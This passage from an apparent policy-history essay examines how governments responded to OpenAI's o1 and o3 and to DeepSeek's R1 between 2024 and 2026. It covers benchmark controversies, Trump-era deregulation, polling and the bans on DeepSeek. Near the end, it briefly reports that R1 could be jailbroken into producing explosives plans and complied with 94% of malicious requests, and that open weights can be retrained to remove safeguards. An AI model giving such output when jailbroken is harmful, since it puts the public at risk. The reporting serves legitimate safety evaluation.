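Dataconomy (2025) reproduces the posts in which Altman gave these numbers. Fast Company (2025) reported the first as "just 1%", but Altman wrote that it was less than 1%. The numbers are daily shares, so more people will have tried a reasoning model at least once. They also describe the summer of 2025. The previous winter, free users had no reasoning model to choose, so the share among them must have been close to zero.

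The figure for subscribers is more surprising because they had paid for the better models, yet on an average day 93% of them did not use one. Willison (2025) took the numbers to show how few people had ever used the menu to switch from GPT-4o, the default. Mowshowitz had predicted something like this when o3 was announced. He wrote that most people would rarely want to ask o3 anything because their everyday questions were easy enough for cheaper models.

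The public therefore saw little of o1 and o3 because most people did not have access to them, and most of those who did had little use for them. Even if OpenAI had made o3 free on the day it was announced, most people would still have had little use for it. ChatGPT, by contrast, was useful to most people because almost everyone has something to write.

GPT-5 gave many people their first regular contact with a reasoning model, but its improved abilities did not make the strongest impression on them. Fast Company described confusion and anger on social media, largely because OpenAI had removed older models that people had grown attached to. Some people evidently cared more about a chatbot's manner than its mathematical ability.

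### Was a muted response reasonable?

Officials who did hear about o3 had good reasons to wait. OpenAI had chosen the tests, and outsiders could not see how the model behaved in ordinary use. The results also had weaknesses that became known over the following days and months.

OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles for ARC-AGI. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, said this raised serious questions about the announcement. An OpenAI researcher replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training material and that the company had not tuned the finished model for the test. Mowshowitz thought the complaint was weak, since the practice set has only a few hundred examples and is meant for training. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much the practice had helped. The puzzles had also become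 less of a barrier, since ARC Prize reported that a large group of low-compute contest programs could together solve 81% of a similar private set.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the test's 300 core problems and had access to their solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement, so many of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but a regulator would probably not accept a test paid for by the company being tested.

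ARC Prize estimates that o3's cheaper run cost about $26 a puzzle and its more expensive run $4,560, whereas ARC Prize had paid people around $5 a puzzle. In the expensive run, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI could not repeat this approach many times, because few questions are worth $10,000 or more to answer.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 did worse on two of the tests. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores on the original puzzles of 41% at the lowest reasoning setting and 53% at the middle one. At the highest setting, the model failed to answer so many puzzles that ARC Prize did not count the result. No version got above 3% on the new, harder puzzles, far below even Chollet's pessimistic forecast. Epoch measured about 10% on FrontierMath, which *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) and other news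 articles reported that month.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the April model was different from the one it had shown in December. It had adapted the April model for chat and given it less computation per question. Dataconomy notes that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that OpenAI had also published a lower figure, in line with Epoch's later result. OpenAI had not hidden the difference, but most people who repeated the 25% did not mention those compute settings.

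The drop was uneven. According to OpenAI's *This week's launches*, the released model scored 69% on SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as in December. Even the lower FrontierMath score of 10% was five times the previous best. The December scores measured what o3 could do regardless of cost, so they are relevant to threats from a hostile government or a rich criminal group. The April scores are more relevant to ordinary users because they measured what a customer could get.

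The retests can't explain why officials were quiet in January, because nobody had done them yet, but they show that doubts about the preview were sensible at the time.

### What happened to the scores afterwards

Later models removed most of the doubt about whether the progress seen in o3 would continue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the best FrontierMath score as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch's corrections to the benchmark in 2026 generally raised scores, so o3's 25% and the later 94% may not be strictly comparable. However, the corrections can explain only part of so large a rise.

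Within about 20 months, developers had far exceeded o3's score, and the method that o1 introduced was one of the main reasons. This weakens the argument that the score was an expensive stunt, but it does not prove that governments should have acted in January 2025, when they could not know what was coming.

Many specialists who could understand benchmark results also underestimated AI progress, which weakens the visibility explanation. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, describes a survey from December 2024 of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems, about the equations of fluid flow. Todd, who expected faster progress than most people, had put the chance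 of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. An official who asked a representative sample of experts about o3 would probably have come away reassured.

Some people who followed the benchmarks closely did better when forecasting only a year ahead. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But Lovely's distinction between insiders who saw the progress and a public that did not is too simple, since most people in the field had not grasped it either.

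### Who noticed

In their article of 23 December, Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib called for "immediate regulatory action" and said that companies could not be left to govern themselves. As evidence, they cited Altman's statement days earlier that he would prefer to have a federal testing framework before releasing another reasoning model. They wanted rules to be in place before models crossed dangerous thresholds, and countries to coordinate. They also wanted Congress and agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to prepare for the effects on workers and the economy.

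These were headings for legislation, not a bill that a member of Congress could introduce. The article also went beyond its evidence by presenting artificial general intelligence as inevitable, largely on the basis of ARC-AGI. The test's designer had just written that passing it did not amount to general intelligence, and a sceptical aide could have found that statement in a few minutes.

The most official acknowledgement of o3 came in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review by 96 experts that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel. The experts stopped writing on 5 December, and OpenAI announced o3 before the report was published in January, so Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the project, added a note about it at the front.

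Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a reasoning test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, with possible consequences for cyberattacks, biological weapons, jobs and human control over AI. He also wrote that there was no evidence yet about o3's effects in the real world, and "no information to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks". He called studying those risks urgent work for the coming weeks and months.

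Any government that opened the report could therefore read about o3 in its first pages, in plain language, from one of the best-known scientists in the field. It would not have found policy recommendations, which the report's terms ruled out, or the concrete danger that Ted Lieu had asked for in 2024.

It did influence how the experts worked. That October they published the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the first of a series of short updates, because Bengio thought the field was moving too quickly for one report a year. He said that training models to reason step by step was one of the main changes since January. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again treated reasoning systems as a leading source of the past year's gains. These publications were a modest but traceable reaction to reasoning models by a body that governments had set up.

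### Ben Buchanan and the missing plan

The White House also knew what was happening. In March 2025, Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that extremely capable AI was likely to arrive soon, probably during Trump's term. He said of his time in government, "We were building a foundation for something that was coming".

Klein found this frustrating. He asked why, if officials believed that the most important technology in history was two or three years away, nobody could say what to do about it beyond restricting exports of computer chips. Buchanan answered that governments should understand a problem before they act on it. He thought officials could see where the trend was going without having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028, and he cited the AI Safety Institute as something his team had built for its successors to use.

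Critics objected to the interview for different reasons. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, agreed that such AI would matter enormously but thought Klein was far too certain that it was close. In Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee accepted that Buchanan was trying to make people take the possibility seriously, but asked what that would involve and, as the title indicates, answered that nobody knew.

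Buchanan was speaking with hindsight, and former officials have a reason to present themselves as far-sighted. But if his account is even roughly accurate, it limits how much low visibility can explain. The president's own adviser saw the progress and expected much more of it, yet no new safety rule followed. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream contained many proposals for testing and reporting, but none on the scale that Buchanan's forecast seemed to call for.

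### Biden's last measures

The Biden administration made two major decisions on AI between o3's announcement and the inauguration. On 13 January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on the export of advanced AI chips. Close allies could buy them freely, rivals such as China could not buy them, and all other countries faced limits. The rule also restricted the export of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The next day Biden signed an executive order to make federal land available for very large AI data centres and the power stations to run them.

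The timing and subject of these measures suggest a possible link to o3. In December, o3 had shown that a model could do better simply by using more computation on each question, which makes chips and electricity more valuable. An official who understood that result might well have wanted these measures.

But work on both measures was too far advanced by December for o3 to have caused them. The chip rule extended export controls that the administration had begun in October 2022, before ChatGPT. Work on the data centres was public by 12 September 2024, when the White House discussed them with Altman and other company heads and set up a task force. OpenAI happened to release o1-preview the same day. Complicated rules also take longer to write than the 24 days, including Christmas, between o3's announcement and the first of the two measures.

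In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said that the chip controls did not depend on any assumption about artificial general intelligence. The administration had justified them by the chips' usefulness for nuclear weapons design and code-breaking. o3 may have given some officials another reason to finish the measures before they left office, but it would not have changed their content.

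The two measures, like the October security memorandum, show that the outgoing administration could still finish what it had prepared, but it had not prepared a response to o3.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain is the best place to test the election explanation, because its Labour government had a secure majority and had already promised rules for the most powerful models. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would come within a year. His government also had an AI Safety Institute, so it could find out what reasoning models could do without relying on newspapers.

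Kyle also wrote a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report* with Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI. They acknowledged that AI's capabilities had continued to improve but did not mention o3, which Bengio discussed a few pages later. They called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" and looked forward to the summit that France was to host in February. They put growth first, but described safety as a condition for people to adopt the technology.

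The British government's main decision on AI that January had the same emphasis. On 13 January it adopted a plan to build more computing power, speed up permission for data centres and bring AI into public services. Like Biden's measures, the plan was not a reaction to o3. The investor Matt Clifford had been working on it since July 2024. By the spring, the government had still not published its promised bill on powerful models.

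The European Union is harder to compare. Its politicians had their own distractions, since a new European Commission had taken office on 1 December, the French government fell three days later, and Germany was heading for an early election in February. The Union also had less need for a new response, because the AI Act already covered models like o3. Its threshold for "systemic risk" was 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training, a tenth of the American figure, and outside estimates put even GPT-4 above it. The duties on providers were due to apply from August 2025.

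Officials and outside experts were meanwhile writing the code of practice that would explain those duties. They published the second draft on 19 December, the day before the o3 announcement, and the third in March. Reasoning models could influence the code's details but not its timetable. In February the Commission also said it would withdraw a proposed law to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. Neither that decision nor the decision to carry out the rules for powerful AI depended on what o3 could do.

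Britain was as quiet about o3 as Washington was, even though no American campaign kept Kyle from introducing his bill. That fits the visibility and threat explanations, since British voters couldn't use o3 and ministers had no specific danger to prevent. It is also consistent with the government caring more about investment than new rules, a preference that was about to become much stronger in Washington.

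## January and February 2025: a new governing coalition

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1-preview and a month after it announced o3. He cancelled Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Over the next three weeks or so, he promoted a $500 billion plan for data centres and made AI "dominance" the aim of federal policy, and his vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he was not there to talk about AI safety. According to the coalition explanation, people with these priorities would have resisted safety rules however capable the new models were.

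### One item in a list of 78

Trump gave no reason for cancelling the AI order. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it between an order that ended COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and one that imposed sanctions on people undermining peace in the West Bank. In the preamble, Trump attacked diversity programmes, Biden's border policy and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI. He later wrote in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) that he had cancelled 78 orders and memoranda that day.

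Trump and his party had promised to cancel Biden's AI order before the public had heard of o1, so the cancellation is weak evidence of what, if anything, he thought of reasoning models.

Trump left some of Biden's AI policies off the list. For the time being, he kept an order Biden had issued six days earlier that opened federal land to very large AI data centres. He also kept the National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024, though he told his national security adviser to review all national security memorandums from Biden's term within 45 days. He objected much more to requirements on AI companies than to government help for them.

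On 21 January Trump appeared at the White House with Sam Altman, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank. They announced Stargate, a joint venture that would immediately spend $100 billion on data centres and aimed to spend $500 billion over four years. Private investors were to provide the money. Fortune (2025) reports that Trump promised executive orders to ensure the data centres had enough energy. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) justifies the plan on the grounds of American leadership, jobs and national security, and mentions artificial general intelligence only near the end.

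Stargate was probably not a reaction to o3, although its timing, like that of Biden's last measures on chips and data centres, might suggest it was. OpenAI wrote that construction was already under way in Texas, and a project of that size takes longer to plan than the month that had passed since o3's announcement.

### Three officials and an action plan

Trump gave his reason for the cancellation on 23 January, in the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that the United States would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The document uses the word "safe" only when it gives the title of Biden's order, and the only fault in AI systems it warns against is "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

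Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, then suspend, revise or cancel whatever hindered American dominance in AI. If cancelling a rule would take time, the agency had to grant every exemption the law allowed until then. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thought the new versions did little to make anyone accountable for the systems.

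Trump also wanted an AI action plan within 180 days. *White House Orders Muscular AI Policy* names the three people responsible for it: Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Michael Waltz, the national security adviser.

Sacks was a venture capitalist who had raised money for Trump's campaign. Kratsios had been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and then a managing director of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Waltz, a former congressman, favoured a hard line on China. They could consult other departments, but none of the three came from an agency that protects consumers or workers. Kratsios also became director of the White House science office. House Democrats questioned him in that role in January 2026 about the administration's attempt to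 limit state AI laws, Scientific American reported.

### Vance in Paris

Vance explained the new policy in a speech on 11 February at the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. AP's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) calls the speech his first on foreign policy. Vance's *Remarks* (2025) makes four main points: American AI should remain the world's standard, "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, AI must be free from ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers. He said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

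Vance named no AI model, and he rejected the forecasts that had led many specialists to take o1 and o3 so seriously. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser, had expected extremely capable AI during Trump's term. Vance said that AI would "never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about replacing workers missed the point. He compared AI to the steam engine, which implies great economic importance but treats AI as a tool. Someone who thinks of AI that way has less reason to worry when it gets better at mathematics.

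Vance was also suspicious of companies that asked for regulation. He said the loudest demands often came from firms that already led the market, and that politicians should ask who would benefit from a safety rule. The question is fair because a licence that only rich companies can afford would protect them from competitors. This argument also gave the administration a reason to distrust requests like the one Altman had made to the Senate in May 2023.

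Near the end of his speech, Vance said he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. These remarks got less attention, but they left the administration some room to act on a threat to national security.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain complained that the declaration dealt too little with national security, and soon afterwards it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kraus notes that the institute said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation.

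### Why investors, opponents of regulation and China hawks agreed

The speech pleased people who wanted different things from it. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised it as a rejection of European regulation and a defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that companies should not need approval before trying something new. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, welcomed the move away from treating AI as a safety issue. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a commentary published on a conservative news site, thought Vance had warned the European Union, Big Tech and the Chinese Communist Party.

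The groups in the coalition could agree to remove Biden's rules, but they agreed on little else, and each had its own objection to safety rules. Investors in start-ups expected the rules to raise costs and favour large companies. Opponents of regulation distrusted federal agencies and did not want to give them a new industry to supervise. People who wanted to compete with China feared that any delay would help it. Many conservatives also believed that "safety" meant teaching chatbots left-wing opinions, and Vance reminded his audience of an image generator that had drawn George Washington as a black man.

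Critics of the administration describe the alliance in similar terms. In Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026), a panel transcript, the writer Edward Ongweso Jr. draws on another author's account of Elon Musk's cost-cutting office. He distinguishes financiers who want a lean state that protects their returns, conservatives who want to undo labour and environmental protections, and a radical fringe that wants to break the state up. In the past, he says, one group usually dominated and the others were junior partners.

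Ongweso adds that the investors behind the AI boom care more about keeping the spending going than about what the technology turns out to be. If so, benchmark scores would matter to them mainly as a way to attract money. But he is guessing at their motives, and some investors surely believe what they say about AI.

Concern about China gave the coalition its strongest argument and turned news of AI progress into a reason to oppose safety rules. In autumn 2024, Kraus reports, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that could surpass the best human minds at every task. The commission took fast progress seriously and concluded that the United States should speed up, whereas senators in 2023 had responded to AI's growing power by asking how to control it. A president who wants dominance can read o3's scores as proof that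 the race is worth winning, so better scores alone would not have changed his policy.

The coalition's members disagreed on other matters. Musk, then one of Trump's closest advisers, wrote the day after the Stargate announcement that its backers did not have the money. Chipmakers wanted to sell abroad, while some China hawks wanted tighter export controls. Vance promised to put American workers first, but several AI companies openly hoped to automate most work. A coalition with these divisions may struggle to agree on a replacement for an executive order, even if it can cancel the order in a day.

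### How safety became Biden's issue

Republican objections to AI rules were recent. In 2023, most of the party's local officials had favoured such rules, as had senators such as Josh Hawley and Lindsey Graham. Since then, AI safety had become associated with different people and causes.

Biden's executive order covered both algorithmic discrimination and weapons, and other documents from his term also mixed subjects. Republicans who disliked the sections on discrimination could reject the whole order, including the duty to report on powerful models. Kraus quotes Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, who in April 2025 accused a non-profit group of promoting safety standards that matched "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Kraus expected the administration to be suspicious of any discussion of AI risk that touched on such subjects, even briefly.

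The association with Biden brought safety advocates few benefits among Democrats. Leicht writes that safety policy was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but not enough that a Democratic victory would have made it law. He points out that no prominent Democrat had campaigned on the party's AI record, that few responded to Vance's speech, and that there was little effort to save the AI Safety Institute or Biden's order.

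Leicht also considers passing safety rules through what is sometimes called Secret Congress, in which the two parties agree on a measure because few voters are watching. This works only for policies that carry little political risk. If a policy has obvious drawbacks, one party can gain by attacking it in public, and safety rules were open to the charge that they would slow growth and help China. Opponents of the rules could appeal to voters' existing concerns, such as the economy, bureaucracy and American strength.

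Leicht is persuasive about Washington in early 2025, though he relies on impressions rather than a count of speeches or bills. His argument applies less well to the states, where Democrats such as Scott Wiener sponsored safety bills. Democrats were also divided before Trump won. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress, for example, opposed Wiener's SB 1047. The AI Now Institute dates the change in federal policy to Biden's last months. It cites a speech on 24 October 2024 in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. Trump inherited this argument for helping AI companies grow, but dropped the safety duties that Biden had combined with it.

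### OpenAI stops asking for rules

Altman testified in the Senate again in May 2025, two years after he had asked it for a licensing agency. In 2023 he had called government intervention "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models". Gary Marcus, who sat beside him at that hearing, writes in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025) that by 2025 Altman was "effectively trying to block AI regulation at every turn". Marcus is a persistent critic of Altman and is describing Altman's position in his own words, but there is little doubt that Altman's emphasis changed.

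It is harder to say whether the companies changed the politics or the politics changed the companies. The order of events helps a little.

| Date | OpenAI | Trump and his party |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for licences | Graham supports a licensing agency |
| December 2023 | | Trump promises to cancel Biden's order |
| July 2024 | | Republican platform repeats the promise |
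| August 2024 | Opposes SB 1047 in California | |
| January 2025 | Announces Stargate at the White House | Trump cancels the order |
| May 2025 | Altman argues against strict regulation | |

The AI Now Institute argues that the companies stopped supporting rules as power shifted towards people who opposed regulation. But its example is OpenAI's lobbying against a safety bill in August 2024, fifteen months after Altman's testimony. Biden was still president then and Harris had a good chance of succeeding him, so OpenAI cannot have changed its position merely to please a government that had already won. OpenAI's change also did not cause Trump's promise, which he had made eight months before the lobbying. Other companies and investors, including Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, had opposed strict rules while Altman was still asking for them.

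A simpler explanation is that supporting regulation is easy until somebody writes a bill. Marcus recalls that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act even while Altman was calling for regulation in Washington, and that Altman once threatened to leave the EU. SB 1047 then proposed specific duties for the company and a date for meeting them. On this reading, OpenAI's interests stayed much the same while the rules came closer.

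After January 2025, politicians and the companies probably reinforced each other. Politicians could cite the companies' warnings about China. The companies had no federal licensing plan to negotiate over, and Vance had made it risky for a large developer to ask for one. By May 2025, the companies' change of message was partly a result of the new coalition, although it had begun as an independent cause of the opposition to safety rules.

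### Voters moved too, but not far

The best evidence on when opinion changed comes from a survey that sociologist Jason Jones pays for himself. Since 18 April 2024, he has asked 11 American adults every day how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence". *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) reports the answers of 8,551 people up to the end of May 2026, on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Average support fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days to 0.46 over the last 30.

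From December 2024 on, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Jones suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party is in power. He also mentions Musk's growing association with AI, which may have put Democrats off, and AI's commercial success, which may have appealed to Republicans. He does not test any of these explanations.

Jones also estimated that the overall trend changed on 18 April 2025, with support rising by about 0.4 points a year before then and falling by about 1 point a year afterwards. He calls this analysis speculative. The standard error is 19 days, so the change could plausibly have come at any time from mid-March to late May.

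OpenAI released the full version of o3 on 16 April, two days before the estimated break, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection. Trump had announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April, people were arguing about Musk's role in government, and few ChatGPT users ever selected a reasoning model. The trend may also have turned gradually rather than in response to a single event. Earlier in the series, support was rising when o1 came out and when OpenAI announced o3, so neither seems to have alarmed the public.

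The difference between the parties has similar problems. Jones has only about 330 respondents a month (eleven a day) to divide by party, and they come from an online panel that does not perfectly represent the country. The survey can show that Republicans and Democrats moved apart around the change of government, but not which event caused it, because the election, the o3 announcement, the inauguration and Stargate all fell within eleven weeks.

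Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), which reports a larger survey, found that the share of Republican supporters who were more concerned than excited about AI fell nine points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%. Among Democratic supporters, the share rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025. Pew asked about feelings rather than support for development, and its figures don't show when the change happened between 2023 and 2025. Still, both surveys found Republicans becoming friendlier to AI relative to Democrats.

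In a separate Pew survey in March 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. A third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. People's answers may have partly reflected who was in power, which would fit Jones's suggestion.

The coalition consisted mainly of politicians, investors and organised interests, who acted before most Republican voters shared their enthusiasm for AI. Those voters did not force the new policy on their leaders. Five months after the inauguration, half of them were still more concerned than excited about AI, and only about one in ten were more excited than concerned.

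### A coalition that came too late for o1

The new governing coalition does not directly explain why officials in Washington, California and London did not react to o1 in the autumn of 2024, because those officials belonged to parties other than Trump's. No known document shows that any of them shelved a response because they expected Trump to undo it.

One could save the explanation by widening it to include everyone who preferred faster development, such as Pelosi, Sullivan and the French government. The wider version is partly right, because the same companies and the same fear of China influenced politicians in several parties and countries. But it is much harder to disprove, because almost any government that fails to regulate AI can count as part of the coalition. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is more cautious. Whittlestone's *Doing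 AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* lists a change of government as one possible reason for the loss of interest in safety, alongside competing priorities and a stronger sense of rivalry over AI.

The explanation is much stronger for 2025. If the federal government had reacted to o3 as quickly as it did to GPT-4, the Senate would have held a hearing around 21 February, ten days after Vance's speech, and the president would have issued an executive order in August. The new coalition therefore held power during most of the period when one would expect a reaction, although it does not explain the lack of one in the first months.

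The Trump administration later eased its opposition to oversight. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking AI companies to submit new models for government review, according to NPR's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026).

### Nelson's objection to the word "deregulation"

Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of Biden's term, calls Trump's AI policy "one of the most interventionist approaches to technology governance" in a generation (*The mirage of AI deregulation*, 2026). She accepts that Trump cancelled safety policies and pressed allies to weaken theirs, but argues that the government kept steering AI by means that people do not usually call regulation. She thinks critics and supporters have both misdescribed the policy.

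On the Data & Society panel, Nelson described this as a rearrangement. The administration restrained agencies that had been looking into fraudulent claims about AI, monopolies and discrimination in hiring, while it used trade policy to control supply chains and bought shares in companies. The House Science Committee Democrats put the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel at nearly 10%, which made the government Intel's largest shareholder. Nelson also counts immigration controls, research funding and the December 2025 order against state AI laws among the administration's tools. In *The Big AI State*, Chen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and emphasises the government's efforts to make data centres less risky to build and to open foreign markets to American AI.

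Nelson's argument matters for counting policy reactions because a search for new safety laws would miss the actions it describes. An agency making a rule normally has to publish a draft and consider objections, whereas a president can negotiate a share purchase in private. Nelson also worries that this gives the president more discretion and the public less chance to hold anyone accountable.

Officials justified these measures by citing jobs, national security and competition, so Nelson's account does not show that they were a response to o1 or o3. A share in Intel gives the government influence over where companies make chips, but it does not require OpenAI to test a model for dangerous abilities or tell anyone the results. Trump had removed the main federal requirement to report those results when he cancelled Biden's order, and none of the measures Nelson lists replaced it.

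## 2025: DeepSeek and the reactions that came later

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as capable as o1, on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. Within three weeks, Nvidia's market value had fallen by a record amount, several governments had restricted DeepSeek's app, and members of Congress had introduced bills aimed at Chinese AI. o1 had drawn none of these reactions, so comparing the two launches helps show what officials react to.

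### A free model at o1's level

OpenAI had said little about how it trained o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) described DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning in much more detail. An experimental version, R1-Zero, had no human-written reasoning to imitate. Its score on the AIME mathematics exam rose from 16% to 78% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The team therefore trained R1 with thousands of readable examples and further rewards for helpful and harmless answers.

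| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, problems solved | 74% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 77% | 72% |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 91% | 91% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human competitors | 89th | 96th |

Each company tested its own model, so small differences mean little.

o1 was mainly for paying subscribers. DeepSeek (2025) put R1 on its website the same day and let anyone download the model, modify it and sell products based on it. R1 also showed users its reasoning, most of which OpenAI hid. Someone with no interest in benchmarks could watch it try an approach, notice a mistake and start again.

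On 27 January, with DeepSeek's app ahead of ChatGPT in Apple's American App Store, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). Shares in Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs, and investors began to doubt that American companies needed to spend so much on chips and data centres.

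Nvidia responded by praising R1 as a "perfect example of Test Time Scaling", which means using extra computation on each answer. OpenAI had demonstrated this technique in September 2024 without disrupting the stock market, and investors became alarmed only when a Chinese company appeared to do it cheaply.

### Bans, bills and a "good development"

Italy's data protection authority, which had acted against ChatGPT in 2023, ordered DeepSeek on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data. Texas banned the app from state government devices the next day, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government use in early February. In mid-February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea on the advice of the country's privacy regulator.

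In Washington, Senator Hawley introduced a bill on 29 January to ban trade with China in AI technology. On 6 February, 17 days after R1's release, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Nextgov's *Lawmakers move to ban DeepSeek’s AI from government devices* (2025) reports that 16 other members co-sponsored it and describes the bill as a response to the app's "sudden emergence".

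*House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices* (Brown, 2025) reports that sponsors of the proposed ban said the Chinese government could use DeepSeek's app for surveillance and misinformation. According to Confino (2025), they proposed the ban after a report linked DeepSeek to a state-backed Chinese telecommunications company barred from the U.S. market.

Nover's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon* compares the bill to the December 2022 law that removed TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, from federal devices. A ban of this kind protects government data but doesn't limit what a reasoning model might help people do, because anyone could still download R1, remove its safeguards and run it on another computer. This suggests that the bill's sponsors were more worried about data than about R1's abilities.

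Trump was relaxed about the app. He called R1 a wake-up call for American industry on the day the stock market fell. Scripps News' *Bipartisan effort to ban DeepSeek on government devices amid national security concerns* reports that he later described it as "a good development" and a cheaper way to use AI.

Others in Washington wanted to know how DeepSeek had caught up. On 16 April, the day OpenAI released the full version of o3, a House committee on competition with China published a report accusing DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers, copying American models and using restricted Nvidia chips. That month the administration also began requiring licences to sell China Nvidia's H20, a chip well suited to running reasoning models, though in July it agreed to let sales resume. Of all the American measures, the chip restriction came closest to treating reasoning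 as an important new capability. Its purpose was to slow China down, and it placed no safety duty on American developers.

Officials could also have raised R1's safety problems. In a revised version of their paper, Guo and colleagues concede that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning made such plans more workable. They add that anyone could retrain a public model to weaken its protections.

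The American government did examine R1's safety, eight months after the model's release. On 30 September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, reported that a version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as evidence that American AI was far ahead, so even this safety test became part of the argument about competition.

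China's leaders treated DeepSeek as a national success. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release, and another with Xi Jinping and prominent business people on 17 February. In April Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI, though he also called for systems to give early warning of its risks. R1 therefore strengthened the case in both Washington and Beijing for developing AI faster.

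### Free access, the market shock and Chinese origin

DeepSeek had put a preview of R1 online in November 2024, as Verdict notes. The preview helps to separate the possible causes of the later reaction. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it was free for up to 50 messages a day, displayed its reasoning and did about as well as o1-preview on several tests. Free access, visible reasoning and Chinese origin were all in place two months before the bans, but no government is known to have responded. The preview did not have downloadable weights or a hit phone app, and it did not set off a stock market panic.

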